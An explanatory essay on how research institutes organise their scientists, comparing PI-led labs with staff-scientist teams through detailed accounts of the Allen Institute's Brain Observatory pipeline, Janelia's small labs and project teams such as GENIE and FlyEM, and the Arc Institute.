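# Staff-Scientist Teams and PI-Led Labs in Research Institutes

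## What separates a staff-scientist team from a PI-led lab?

A research institute employs scientists mainly to do research, with little or no teaching. Many institutes are made up of university-style labs. In each lab, one senior scientist, the principal investigator (PI), decides what to study, and a small group of mostly younger researchers does much of the work. Other institutes rely on professional teams. They choose a project first, then hire scientists, engineers and technicians as long-term staff to carry it out together.

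The funder usually chooses between a staff-scientist team and a PI-led lab. In 2003 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was preparing to spend $100 million on a map of the mouse brain, and the plan was to fund a consortium of academic neuroscience centres around the United States. Allan Jones, who had just joined the effort, recalls in Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science* (2012) that Allen rejected the plan because combining the pieces from many sites would be too hard. Allen wanted the work done in one building in Seattle.

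Funders of AI safety work face the same choice. They can back a researcher with her own questions about why a model behaves as it does, or pay a standing team to run the same tests on every new model. An organisation set up for one of these jobs may do the other badly.

### Roles and units

The PI leads a lab, chooses its research questions and is responsible for its results. PIs are called "group leaders" at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and "core investigators" at the Arc Institute in California. A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate who holds a temporary training post in a PI's lab, often hoping to lead their own lab later.

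A staff scientist is a trained researcher who is employed long-term by a lab or institute but does not lead a lab. Panellists at a 2023 American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) discussion of the job could not agree on one definition, writes Steven Del Signore, a staff scientist at Brandeis University, in ASCB's *Demystifying the Staff Scientist Role in Academic Labs*. Some staff scientists are technical specialists, while others manage part of a lab, write grants or train students. American university labs in biology and biomedicine employ more than 8,000 of them.

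A staff scientist can work inside a PI's lab, but in a staff-scientist team, staff fill nearly all of the posts. The team's head manages a shared project, whereas a PI pursues a personal research programme.

A core facility is a shared service whose expert staff do technical work, such as electron microscopy or cell culture, for many labs. The labs still decide what to send it. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of standard steps, each done by specialists, that turns samples into comparable data. An atlas is a complete, standardised reference dataset made for other people to use. The Allen Institute released its first atlas in 2006, a map of where more than 20,000 genes are active in the adult mouse brain. An atlas needs to be complete and standardised so that a researcher who looks up an obscure gene can find it and know that it was measured in the same way as all the others.

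### The Allen Institute, Janelia and Arc

Three American institutes in the life sciences show how the structures work in practice.

| Institute | Founded | Funder | Headcount | Main unit of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Seattle | 2003 | Paul Allen at first; now mainly the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation that his estate paid for | More than 700 | Staff teams on shared projects, within large science divisions |
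| Janelia Research Campus, Ashburn, Virginia | 2006 (opened) | Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a medical research philanthropy | About 600 | Small labs under group leaders |
| Arc Institute, Palo Alto, California | 2021 | Private donors, among them Patrick Collison and Vitalik Buterin | More than 400 | Labs under core investigators, beside five technology centers |

Allen's headcount comes from an undated page, the Allen Institute's *Solving the mysteries of bioscience*, and is probably low. According to GeekWire's *The neural dynamics of teamwork*, the institute expected to grow from about 600 to 700 people in 2022. Its wage bill, excluding executives, then rose by 55%, from $73 million in 2022 to $114 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Allen Institute*. Janelia's figure of about 600 comes from a flyer, also undated. It is probably some years old, because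 the flyer names one current research area and Janelia's *About Us* dates the start of the next to 2022. One of Arc's job notices puts its staff at more than 300, but the Arc Institute's home page now reports "400+", which is likely the more recent figure because Arc is young and still growing.

The Allen Institute's main funder has changed since its founder died in 2018. The Fund for Science and Technology, which launched in 2025, is the institute's main supporter, according to the Fund's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* (2026).

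All three institutes combine staff-scientist teams with PI-led labs, in different proportions. The Allen Institute lists Investigators on its staff, some of them labelled "team leader", alongside the scientists and engineers who run its pipelines. Janelia began with small labs and added staff-run project teams, which turn a lab's prototype into a tool or dataset for wide use. Arc planned from the start to put its labs next to technology centers, staff-run groups that each develop and apply one family of methods. A single lab can also be mixed. The Arc Institute's *Become a Science Fellow* page listed openings for both a postdoc and a staff scientist in one PI's lab. The comparison that follows is therefore between two ways of organising work rather than three institutes.

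### Five differences

In a PI-led lab the PI chooses the question, though seldom with complete freedom. The Arc Institute said in its founding statement that it is betting on people, so it leaves the choice to investigators and does not ask them for specific project ideas. Janelia narrows the choice a little by picking a research area for about 15 years and recruiting group leaders who want to work in it. At universities, funding agencies also have a large say. Arc's founders had earlier run Fast Grants, a quick funding scheme for Covid research, and nearly 80% of its recipients told them that they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding as they liked. The question was hypothetical, and people may overrate how bold they would be, but the answers suggest that many of these scientists were not working on their first choice.

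A staff team gets its question from the institute's leaders or its funder, often before anyone on the team is hired. The Allen Institute opened with four employees and a single project, the mouse atlas, so it had no place for people who wanted to study something else.

The two structures also employ different people on different terms. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019), written by Janelia's leaders, reports that 190 people worked in its 41 labs, not counting group leaders, or between four and five per lab. Half were postdocs and 10% were PhD students, all trainees who would soon move on, and the other 40% were scientific staff. Janelia appoints postdocs for one year at a time and for five years at most. Its project teams and shared facilities, by contrast, consisted almost entirely of scientific staff. The Allen Institute's staff list is more like a company's,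 with numbered grades of research associate, scientist and software engineer, and separate project managers.

Long-term employment is not a job for life, however. Allen's first employees had three-year contracts. Nobody at Janelia has tenure, not even the group leaders, many of whom gave up tenured university posts to go there.

Funding goes to a person in the lab model and to a project in the team model. A university PI wins grants and pays people out of them, so a staff scientist's job in that lab is at risk if a grant runs out. Janelia and Arc both replace the grants with internal money. A new group leader at Janelia gets enough to support two lab members, plus the use of shared facilities. Rubin and O'Shea estimate that this is equivalent to a group of five in an ordinary university department, because the group leader has no grants to write or classes to teach. They run the system they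 are judging, but their reasoning is plausible. Arc covers an investigator's salary, staff and projects for renewable eight-year terms, and expected its labs to grow to between 10 and 20 people.

A project budget, by contrast, lets the person in charge shift money to whichever step is holding up the rest, for example by buying another microscope or hiring another programmer. It also needs a patron who will commit a large sum early. When Paul Allen committed his first $100 million, the atlas was already the chosen project, according to the Allen Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003). His institute recorded $299 million in contributions in 2016, then spent more than its income in each of the next four years. The money need not all come from one donor. Government grants supplied 30% of the institute's revenue in 2024, according to Impala's *Allen Institute*,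 though Janelia accepts no government grants.

Staff-scientist teams and PI-led labs therefore judge success differently. A PI succeeds by finding something new and publishing it, and so does a postdoc, who will soon need those papers to get a job. Rubin and O'Shea concede that this causes trouble even at Janelia. Nearly all its scientists will eventually work elsewhere, and other employers tend to judge them by their place in the author list, so spending years on a group effort is risky. A staff-scientist team succeeds by meeting its target. Jones, then Allen's chief executive, told Site Selection magazine that the institute borrowed from both academia and biotech and used goals and milestones. A large dataset that arrives on time, meets its standard and contains no surprises is a full success for a team, but could be a waste of three years for a postdoc.

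The last difference is what happens when the leader leaves. A lab normally closes or moves with its PI, because the questions were the PI's own. Janelia plans for this. It appoints group leaders for up to ten years, with a review after five. At the end of that time, some can compete to take their HHMI support to another institution, and those who do not pass the ten-year review get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million. The other lab members find new posts and take with them much of what they know about making the methods work. PIs on the ASCB panel gave this as a reason to employ a staff scientist who stays and remembers how things are done.

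A staff-scientist team can carry on after its head leaves. Jones stepped down in January 2022 after 18 years at the Allen Institute, and the institute kept growing under his successor. One smooth handover at the top of an institute is weak evidence about teams in general, but it is hard to imagine a lab doing the same. The danger for a team is that its project ends or a funder changes its mind, which may leave a whole group of specialists with nothing to do.

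### One task in both structures

Suppose someone wants to know the level of one protein in 1,000 tissue samples. The numbers in this example are invented but reasonable.

In the PI-led lab, the PI suspects that the protein builds up with age and asks a postdoc to test this. He spends 20 working days getting the method to work. He then processes five samples a day, doing everything himself from thawing the tissue to entering the result. The full set would take him another 200 days, close to a working year.

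He may well not finish. Around sample 150, he notices that a few samples contain none of the protein, which is odder and more interesting than the original question. The PI tells him to drop the rest and find out why. If the protein really is missing, the lab has a discovery, but the remaining 850 samples stay in the freezer.

If the PI insists on all 1,000 samples, the postdoc might leave for another job at sample 600, and a PhD student would take over with a new batch of chemicals and slightly different habits. If the later readings came out a little higher, the lab might never know whether the cause was biological or the handover. The PI could avoid some of this by sending the samples to a core facility, whose staff would run them all on one machine, but her lab would still have to choose and prepare them and wait its turn.

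The staff team starts much more slowly, doing 200 days of work before it runs its first real sample. Its project lead first writes down what the team will measure, in what units and with how much error. An engineer adapts a machine to take samples in trays, a programmer builds the database, and a scientist writes the procedure. They also agree on quality control (QC) checks, with set thresholds that data must pass before release. One check might reject any sample whose two repeat readings differ by more than 10%.

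The staff-scientist team then works quickly. One person prepares samples, another runs the machine, and another reviews the results, and together they finish 20 samples per person-day. They rerun samples that fail a check. Someone on this team also notices the samples with no protein, but she flags them in the database and the work continues. The team produces 1,000 comparable measurements that anyone can download, and leaves the missing protein for a scientist with the time and freedom to investigate it.

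Counting only labour, the lab needs 20 days plus one day for every five samples, and the team needs 200 days plus one day for every 20 samples. For 1,000 samples, the lab needs 220 days and the team 250. At 1,200 samples, both need 260 days. At 10,000, the lab would need 2,020 days and the team 700.

Actual set-up costs vary enormously, and a harder measurement would greatly change the number of samples at which the two cost the same. At around 1,000 samples, though, labour costs are about the same, and who will use the data is a better basis for choosing between them. A PI testing one hypothesis can tolerate missing samples, or a different person taking over the measurements halfway through, as long as the effect she is looking for is large. Someone who downloads the data five years later to compare sample 3 with sample 903, for a purpose nobody on the project thought of, needs a complete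 series measured consistently throughout.

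## How does the Allen Institute organise staff to produce an atlas?

The Allen Institute developed its method for the mouse gene atlas and has reused it for other subjects, including gene activity in the human brain, the long-range wiring of the mouse brain and the firing patterns of single neurons. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) is an insiders' account of what these surveys have in common. Staff collect all the data in the same way, under strict quality control, and collect far more than a normal study would. They do this without a particular hypothesis in mind, so people with very different questions can use the data. Astronomers have long surveyed the sky in the same way.

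The Allen Brain Observatory, which the institute began planning around 2012, extended the method to the activity of the living brain. It is a set of standard instruments and procedures for recording individual neurons in awake animals. It was first used to survey the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. This was harder than mapping genes because the genes active in a cell change slowly, while a neuron may respond strongly to a picture and hardly at all to the same picture a minute later, even if the mouse seems calm. The staff therefore had to show many mice the same things many times each.

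### One mouse, start to finish

In his May talk *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex*, Christof Koch (2016) set out the steps and how long each takes. Koch was then president and chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, the original part of the organisation.

Animal-care and colony-management staff breed the mice. Added genes make one population of each mouse's neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. The survey eventually used 14 genetic lines of mice, each of which labels a different population, often in a single layer of the cortex.

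A surgeon then fits a small window over the visual cortex so that a microscope can image the brain. The mouse is between 37 and 63 days old at this point, according to *Population coupling predicts the plasticity of stimulus responses in cortical circuits* (Sweeney and Clopath, 2020), a later study that used the data. The operation takes a day and recovery takes two weeks. In a small lab, the same person often operates and runs the experiment. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, a newer division that also records from awake mice, has a dedicated surgery team, according to its page *Scientific Instrumentation & Process Engineering*.

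Next, imaging staff map the animal's visual areas in two rounds of about a week each, using a camera that picks up slight changes in the light reflected by active brain tissue. The borders of these areas differ slightly from mouse to mouse, so an operator who aimed the microscope by eye could assign neurons to the wrong area. Staff map every mouse, even those whose layout looks obvious.

The mouse then spends two weeks getting used to the equipment. Staff hold its head still while it stands on a disc that turns if the mouse chooses to run. Neural Dynamics now has a separate behaviour team that works with mice on such equipment.

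The main recordings take three to four weeks. An operator places the mouse under a two-photon microscope, which uses a laser to image glowing cells below the surface of the brain, and runs the same programme of stimuli for every mouse in the survey. The programme lasts three hours, split over three sessions, and includes moving and still stripes, patterns of dots, photographs, blank periods and film clips, including part of Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*.

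In the last week, after the mouse has died, the institute's anatomy staff image its whole brain in thin slices to establish exactly where the recordings came from. They match the images to a standard three-dimensional brain, which the institute made by averaging 1,675 specimens, so that researchers can compare neurons at the same position in different mice. The sequence, from surgery to slicing, takes ten or eleven weeks.

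Software staff process each recording so that researchers outside the institute can use it. Their programs outline each cell, separate cells that overlap and subtract the background glow. They then line up the resulting traces with the stimuli and the mouse's running speed and pupil width. All of this goes into one file per session for each animal, in a standard format called Neurodata Without Borders (NWB). The institute puts copies in three online stores and supplies a free software package for finding and opening them. It also publishes the raw recordings for people who want to do the processing themselves.

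The institute releases only data that pass quality control, and animals can drop out long before that stage. For the first release, in July 2016, Koch counted 53 surgeries but only 25 mice, and did not explain the gap. Some animals may have needed a second operation or may still have been in progress, but some had probably failed a check. The 25 mice supplied 353 recording sessions, about 14 each.

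Three more releases followed. By the time the team published its main analysis, it had collected data from 243 mice, and the dataset now covers more than 63,000 neurons in six visual areas. Seven people had built and maintained the hardware, 25 had collected data and 25 had worked on algorithms and software, with a little overlap. De Vries and colleagues also mention project managers, and they doubt that most academic labs could assemble such a team. The institute released the data before its scientists had published their analysis, which would be unusual for a postdoc to do.

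### The cost of changing a protocol

If someone found a better way to do the surgery after 120 of the 243 mice, a PI could adopt it the next day. The pipeline has mice at every stage of a ten-week sequence, so the first complete data from the new method would arrive about ten weeks later, and all data until then would come from the old method.

The bigger problem with changing the surgery partway through is that the mice would be harder to compare. The 243 mice came from 12 genetic lines, or about 20 per line. If the change came halfway through every line, each would have about ten mice from before and ten from after, and an average over all 20 would mix the two. It would be worse if some lines were finished before the change and others started after it, because the surgery could then cause an apparent difference between two types of neuron. The team could test both methods on a few animals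 to measure the shift, or start again, but either would use up mice and microscope time meant for the survey.

The institute has found that results can differ substantially between instruments. After the microscope survey, its staff surveyed the same six areas with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that detect the electrical signals of many neurons at once. They recorded more than 40,000 units that passed quality control, a unit being a set of signals that software attributes to one neuron. A simple comparison of the two datasets shows substantial discrepancies for the same visual areas, de Vries and colleagues report. They could reconcile the results only by allowing for the biases of each instrument and of the processing. Everybody knew which data came from which instrument, but a switch partway through one dataset, with poor records, would be much harder to correct.

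Later steps are easier to change, as long as someone has kept the raw recordings. Outside researchers ran six programs on the raw Neuropixels data, each of which estimates which signals came from which neuron. In one session, more than 1,000 units (possible neurons) appeared in the output of only one program, and just 73 in the output of five or more. Tests on simulated data suggested that most of the units found by a single program were false positives. The institute had used only one of the six programs. Because the raw data are public, anyone can redo that step without operating on another mouse.

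Even a small late change can inconvenience users. When the institute updated its Neuropixels files to the latest version of the NWB format, older versions of its own software could no longer open them.

### A shared team of engineers

In *Next-generation brain observatories*, Koch, Svoboda and colleagues (2022) recommend standardising the components of an experiment while letting the experiment itself vary. They argue that if the hardware and control software are standard, staff can easily move a camera or reprogram a task.

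The Allen Institute gives much of this work to its Scientific Instrumentation and Process Engineering (SIPE) team, which the Institute's *Meet the SIPE team* calls the "brains behind the brains". SIPE's engineers design and build equipment with the scientists who will use it. This equipment includes a running wheel with adjustable resistance, a virtual-reality rig in which mice search for rewards by sight, sound and smell, and a machine that cuts tissue into extremely thin slices. Most of their behaviour equipment follows Harp, an open standard that lets devices communicate and synchronises them to within a millisecond. An engineer can therefore add a Harp treadmill to a rig without working out from scratch how to match its timing to the neural recordings.

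The team also maintains what it builds. One SIPE engineer, Miki Lee, who trained in aerospace and space engineering, looks after instruments across the brain science division and designs automated equipment for electrical recording, according to the Allen Institute's *Miki Lee*. Cliff Slaughterbeck, who managed a group that built instruments for the pipelines, came from a failed start-up that had designed a desktop mass spectrometer, according to the Allen Institute's *Cliff Slaughterbeck*. Even if a five-person lab could afford such an engineer, it would seldom have enough work to keep one busy all year.

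SIPE serves the whole institute, which now has seven main divisions, called "science accelerators". They cover brain science, cell science, neural dynamics, immunology, synthetic biology, brain health and AI biodesign. Several began as named institutes. According to the Allen Institute's employer profile on a job board, Brain Science dates to 2003, Cell Science to 2014, Immunology to 2018 and Neural Dynamics to 2021. The newest, AI BioDesign, started in 2026 with money from the Fund for Science and Technology. Its researchers come from the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, and they plan to release open AI models and datasets for designing biological systems.

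Not all engineers are in the shared team. The Allen Institute's staff list includes a mechanical engineer and a hardware engineering manager in brain science, and a developer of automated processes in immunology. Some staff belong to more than one group, such as a research associate listed under both brain science and brain health. An advantage of a shared team is that its engineers can move to another division's work when a project ends.

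### The argument for team science

The Observatory was part of a ten-year programme, begun in 2012, to understand the structure and function of the cortex. In his 2016 talk, Koch said the Allen Institute for Brain Science had 310 staff and a budget of $75 million for the year, or about $240,000 per employee, including equipment and overheads. About 100 of the staff worked on the Observatory. At that average, the Observatory would have cost roughly $24 million a year, close to a third of the budget, though its microscopes may have made it more expensive than the institute's other projects.

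That year Koch and Allan Jones, the chief executive, defended this way of working in an essay for the journal *Neuron*. GeekWire quotes them as arguing that a professor and her trainees, working alone, "will not tame the vast beast that is the genome and the brain". They took as their models the physicists who found the Higgs boson and those who detected gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, where the Higgs was found, involved more than 10,000 scientists and engineers.

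Koch and Jones also advised that team members agree on specific common goals, make decisions openly, share responsibility and credit, and talk often, both formally and informally. Biomedical researchers often fail to repeat experiments, so to help them, Koch and Jones wanted every paper to include its full analysis code and every dataset to go into a curated public store in a common format. By then, the institute had made more than three petabytes (three million gigabytes) of its own data public.

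They were defending the institute they ran, and physics is an imperfect guide to neuroscience. The search for the Higgs boson had a single, clear goal. Koch later conceded the difference, writing with colleagues that in neuroscience "precisely defined, unitary goals are more elusive" because researchers study many species, behaviours and questions. This weakens the argument for a single giant project, but not the argument for sharing expensive equipment and expert staff, which does not depend on everyone seeking the same answer.

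The Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* (2016) reports that the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget proposed medium-sized collaborations that scientists would organise themselves. In the same series of articles, Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, argued that small, flexible teams may be better at working out a new idea and testing it for the first time.

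Mainen and Pouget helped to build such a collaboration, the International Brain Laboratory, in which ten labs in Europe and the United States train mice on the same task and record with the same type of probe. It shows that a standard method can work in more than one building, which Paul Allen doubted when he rejected a consortium in 2003. But Koch and colleagues warn that spreading the latest methods across many labs becomes much harder as the methods become more complex and expensive. Their paper, which Fairhall, Mainen and Pouget co-wrote, proposes central observatories. These three had not necessarily changed their minds, since the proposal leaves new ideas and first experiments to individual labs.

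### Are maps knowledge?

Two years before the Observatory's first release, the Harvard neuroscientist Florian Engert raised a more basic objection in *The Big Data Problem* (2014). He was writing about the US government's BRAIN Initiative and a project to map the brain's wiring, but his argument applies equally well to the Allen Institute.

He began with the size of the data, which he thought people worried about too much. Scanning a whole mouse brain with an electron microscope would produce about 500 petabytes of images, but scientists want to extract from them a list of which neurons connect to which. A mouse brain has about 100 million neurons, and if each makes 1,000 connections, the list has 100 billion entries and takes up a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Recording the activity of every neuron for 1,000 seconds would also produce about 500 petabytes of video, but the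 times at which each neuron fired would take up only 500 gigabytes.

If storage is manageable, the hard part is deciding what to measure and why. Engert argued that experimental design turns "a useless map into an invaluable resource", and that scientists should work out what they want to know, and what an answer would look like, before they collect anything. His models were old studies of small systems, such as work on how weakly electric fish avoid having their signals jammed.

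Engert accepted industrial science where the product was clear. He was happy to have contractors produce wiring diagrams, as labs had already done with DNA sequencing and the breeding of genetically modified mice, because a wiring diagram can be specified, priced and divided into milestones. He thought it "ludicrous" to expect the same of recordings of whole-brain activity, because nobody could say what the finished product would be. He wanted each lab to have the technology and adapt it to its own experiment.

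The Observatory avoided this problem by narrowing the task. It surveyed a set number of neuron types in six areas of one part of the brain, testing them all with the same three hours of stimuli. Staff could plan, count and check this work, but the stimuli limited what anybody could learn. The mice in these first surveys only watched, with nothing to decide or remember, and several users later asked for different stimuli. A later survey gave the mice a visual task.

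There is also good evidence that other people found the maps useful. By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the two datasets, with first authors from 50 institutions, according to de Vries and colleagues. Many used the recordings to test software, such as programs that find cells in microscope videos, so fewer than 104 reported discoveries about the brain. Some of the discoveries were ones that nobody at the institute had planned. One group looked at 2,365 neurons and found that seeing a striped pattern once weakened a neuron's response to the same pattern up to 22 seconds later, even if other patterns came in between. Other groups could study the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, because every probe aimed at the visual cortex and the thalamus below it also passed through the hippocampus.

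These results count against Engert's view that the ideas should come before the data, but they also support part of his argument, because in each case somebody still had to bring a question. Another group wanted to know why activity in the visual thalamus and the visual cortex rises and falls together. The Allen recordings were consistent with their explanation, that the cortex inherits its rhythm from its input. To test it, they made their own recordings while silencing the cortex, and the rhythms of the two areas stayed as closely linked as before. A survey of animals passively watching a screen can show that two things go together, but finding out why usually requires interfering with one of them.

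A survey can also correct a bias in what small labs choose to study. Much of what neuroscientists knew about vision came from recordings in which the experimenter tuned the stimulus to suit each neuron, usually in one area at a time. The Observatory recorded whatever neurons it found. The largest group did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and the press reported the result under headlines such as Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. A lab that kept only neurons with reliable responses could have missed this. Engert could fairly reply that the programme may have left out whatever those neurons respond to. Its three hours of stripes, photographs and film were a narrow test for a survey that, according to Michael Buice, one of its scientists, aimed to study how the cortex computes, using vision as a convenient case.

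It is harder to say how much the pipeline contributed to the reuse. A public archive called CRCNS holds 150 neuroscience datasets, mostly from ordinary labs and in no common format. De Vries and colleagues could find reuse of only 28 of them, and only four had been reused more than ten times. These figures are weaker evidence for professional, standardised data than they appear, because small labs can produce widely used datasets and counts of reuse miss a good deal. One of the archive's most popular datasets came from a lab at Janelia, and de Vries and colleagues estimate that more than 100 papers have probably used it, although a citation search finds only five. The Allen staff also keep their own count of reuse, and the eight scientists they interviewed about users' views had all succeeded in publishing. People who had given up on the files would have been more informative about the difficulties.

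Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon took a middle position in *Putting big data to good use in neuroscience*, published in the same year as Engert's paper. They welcomed large datasets but argued that the field would need to standardise and combine different kinds of data and give theorists a central role. The Allen Institute's pipeline standardises and combines its own data well, but the institute relies on the rest of the field for many of the theories.

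### Outside scientists and the pipeline

OpenScope, an Allen Institute programme, lets those theorists ask questions before the data are collected. Scientists anywhere can propose an experiment, and Observatory staff run the selected experiments on the existing equipment. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, funds OpenScope through the BRAIN Initiative. Reviewers judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them, which should help people from less famous institutions.

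OpenScope resembles a core facility, but the outside scientist does not need to prepare samples. A group that works only with computers can get recordings from live mice without a surgeon, a microscope or an animal house. One project, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Timothy Lillicrap, followed the cell bodies and outer branches of neurons in the mouse visual cortex over several days. Another, with the consciousness researcher Giulio Tononi, measured how varied the activity of different groups of neurons is in response to different stimuli.

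OpenScope lets outside researchers choose the question, but the equipment still limits what they can ask. Koch and colleagues write that any such service loses the savings from doing one thing many times if it accepts every species, behaviour and type of measurement, but that few researchers will want to use it if it standardises too much.

They suggest handling this with two kinds of project. In the first, one investigator or a small team would propose a focused experiment using a task the staff already know how to run, perhaps to test a theory or to study mouse models of Alzheimer's disease. In the second, a larger group would design a new task, test it in their own labs and then ask the observatory to run it at scale with recordings from across the brain. Once the staff had learned to run the new task, anyone could propose a small project using it.

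## How do small labs and project teams work together at Janelia?

Koch and colleagues propose that small labs invent experiments and a central staff run them at scale. Janelia does something similar on a single campus, though its founders did not plan to. They built it for very small labs, then added professional teams when they saw that the labs could invent tools but often could not finish them.

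### Small labs by design

HHMI decided to build Janelia in 2001. It was already paying about 300 investigators, most of them running labs at universities, and could have paid for 60 more instead. It chose a campus because it wanted research that universities were badly set up to do. Gerald Rubin, the founding director, and O'Shea therefore judge Janelia by whether anyone else would have done the same work in the same period, which they call the "deletion test". Rubin returned to this test when he explained the changes of 2026.

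Janelia's planners decided how people would work before they chose research topics. Their main models were Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory that developed the transistor, and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England. The LMB never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, according to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, yet its scientists won Nobel prizes on eight occasions for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980. Both laboratories had small groups whose leaders did experiments themselves, and both funded research internally. Successful laboratories alone are weak evidence of what makes a laboratory succeed, since some undistinguished institutes may have been run the same way, but the planners had a specific reason for each feature they copied.

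Rubin argued that small labs encourage scientists to talk to people in other labs. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, written soon after the campus opened, he cites sociological research showing that people interact meaningfully with only about 20 others. In a lab of 20, lab-mates can account for nearly all of those people, so labs of that size stop talking to each other. Someone in a lab of six has room for about 15 people elsewhere, and Janelia therefore capped its groups at six. The figure of 20 is rough, and Rubin did not name the studies behind it. But small labs also have a practical reason to talk to others, because a lab of four has to look elsewhere for the programmer or microscope builder that a lab of 20 could employ itself.

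Small labs also let leaders keep working at the bench. Rubin took a survey of HHMI's own investigators as confirmation that most university professors who ran labs no longer had time to do experiments. Janelia frees its group leaders from teaching and grant-writing to give them that time. Rubin also thought that the short terms and rules of outside grants made it awkward to work across disciplines. In Janelia's early days, each group received about $1 million a year for research.

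Janelia doesn't offer tenure, an idea it took partly from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, where nearly all group leaders leave after the same number of years, however good they are. The rationale is that people compete less and help each other more if almost nobody can win a permanent post. Janelia gives its senior group leaders, about a third of the total, seven-year terms that it can renew once.

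A lab this small depends on shared facilities. Janelia's expert staff design and make instruments, write software, breed genetically modified animals, culture cells and run electron microscopes for every lab on the campus. The campus is deliberately remote, 55 kilometres up the Potomac from Washington, to keep it away from ordinary academic habits. More than a quarter of the people who work there also live there.

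The labs have stayed small. In 2019 they still averaged fewer than five people besides the leader. In a recruitment notice with a November 2025 deadline, Janelia offered new group leaders two paid scientists, rising to four if they passed the five-year review.

### Why Janelia added project teams

Putting people who build tools next to people who need them sped up the development of new instruments and methods, as the founders had hoped. But Rubin and O'Shea found that small labs often could not scale these tools up, so Janelia created project teams with different management and a different mix of staff.

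Small labs struggled to refine calcium sensors, the glowing proteins that reveal neural activity in the Allen Brain Observatory's mice. Biologists made the first sensors soon after they cloned green fluorescent protein, the jellyfish protein that many of the sensors are built on. According to Janelia, several research groups on three continents then needed another fifteen years to make the sensors useful for studying the brain. Once an inventor has published the idea for a sensor, a postdoc gains little from spending years making it 30% brighter.

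The GENIE (Genetically-Encoded Neuronal Indicator and Effector) project team does that work. Janelia's *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025) describes the steps. A lab supplies a prototype that works well biochemically but poorly in a brain. GENIE's staff make hundreds or thousands of variants of the protein and test them in cultured neurons, which predict well how a sensor will behave in an animal. They pick out the mutations that make it faster, brighter or more sensitive, combine them, and test the combinations. Janelia's biology labs then try the best candidates in live animals. The labs get the tool before anyone else, and GENIE learns about its faults before releasing it publicly.

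In 2025 the team presented two new sensors made this way, for chemicals that neurons use to signal each other. One detects GABA, which quiets neurons. Loren Looger's lab had built the prototype, and people inside and outside Janelia had used it with mixed results. GENIE and the inventors screened nearly 4,000 variants to make it faster and more sensitive. The other sensor detects glutamate, which excites neurons. The team screened more than 9,000 variants and released two versions, one fast and one whose glow lasts longer, for biologists who wanted to record from larger areas.

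At an assumed, generous rate of 20 variants a week, one postdoc would need nearly nine years to make and test 9,000, and Janelia lets postdocs stay for five. Glenn Turner, who directs GENIE and also heads a Janelia lab, calls this work "the scale of a team, not the scale of a person".

The best evidence that the extra work is worthwhile is how many people use the results. By 2019, the three papers on GCaMP, GENIE's best-known family of calcium sensors, had received more than 3,600 citations. Addgene, a non-profit that distributes DNA for research, had sent out more than 4,800 copies of the GCaMP DNA that Janelia's scientists deposited there. Rubin and O'Shea chose their most successful example, but people who cite a tool have often used it, so these citation counts are more informative than most.

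Rubin and O'Shea liken a project team to a biotech start-up. Its staff have different skills from its customers. GENIE, for example, employs protein engineers to make sensors for people who study brains. A team is often larger than any of the labs, and its project leader is responsible for finishing on time and on budget. The leader answers to a steering committee of lab heads, other project leaders, visitors and senior managers, according to Janelia's *Project Team Organization*. A second committee, of scientific leaders and managers, reviews all the teams together every quarter. Twice a year, a panel of scientific experts reviews the larger projects, and its comments go to Janelia's advisory board. The board has to approve the set of projects before the trustees fund it.

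Group leaders sit on the steering committees, so the labs have a say in what the teams build. The teams are supervised far more closely than group leaders, who have one formal review in their first five years. Managers look at each team every three months, so they can change its course gradually.

### FlyEM and the map of a fly's nervous system

FlyEM, another project team, makes connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of the fruit fly's nervous system. Making a connectome takes far more labour, and more kinds of expertise, than making a sensor.

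In *Building the Team to Build the Connectome* (2019), Stephen Plaza, who managed FlyEM at the time, compared two ways of organising the work. A single organisation that does every step itself is efficient and keeps everyone on one goal, but it is expensive and can become inward-looking. A loose group of labs is cheaper and more flexible, but each lab tends to drift towards its own interests. FlyEM combined the two. It had about 22 staff whose only goal was the map, including around five software and algorithm engineers, three experienced biologists, an expert in preparing samples, two managers and 11 technicians who checked and labelled the images.

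Labs with other goals supplied the rest. At Janelia, Harald Hess's lab worked on the imaging and Stephan Saalfeld's on aligning the images. Google provided machine learning. When FlyEM needed more programmers or people to check images, it borrowed them from Janelia's shared services, so it could grow for a year or two without hiring permanently. More than 100 people worked at some point on the hemibrain, a map of about half a fly's brain that the team released in 2020.

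Most of the labour goes into correcting the output of software. A program divides electron microscope images of the tissue into pieces, each of which should belong to one neuron. It can break a neuron into fragments or fuse two neurons into one, and people called proofreaders find and fix these mistakes. A single bad error can reroute a large part of the mapped network. Plaza (2020), in *Recipe for a Connectome*, estimated the work for a complete fly nervous system of more than 100,000 neurons.

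| Step | Estimated labour |
|---|---|
| Mark the cell body of every neuron | More than 50 days |
| Separate neurons that the software has fused, in the largest pieces | 6 years |
| Accept or reject proposed joins between the largest pieces | 1 year |
| Examine each neuron for large errors that remain | 15 years |
| Accept or reject about 2 million proposed joins that include smaller pieces | 10 years |
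| Join leftover pieces by hand | 15 years |
| Check samples of the connections that the software has found | 2 years |
| Group similar neurons together | 1 year |
| Classify and verify the neurons (experts only) | 2 years |

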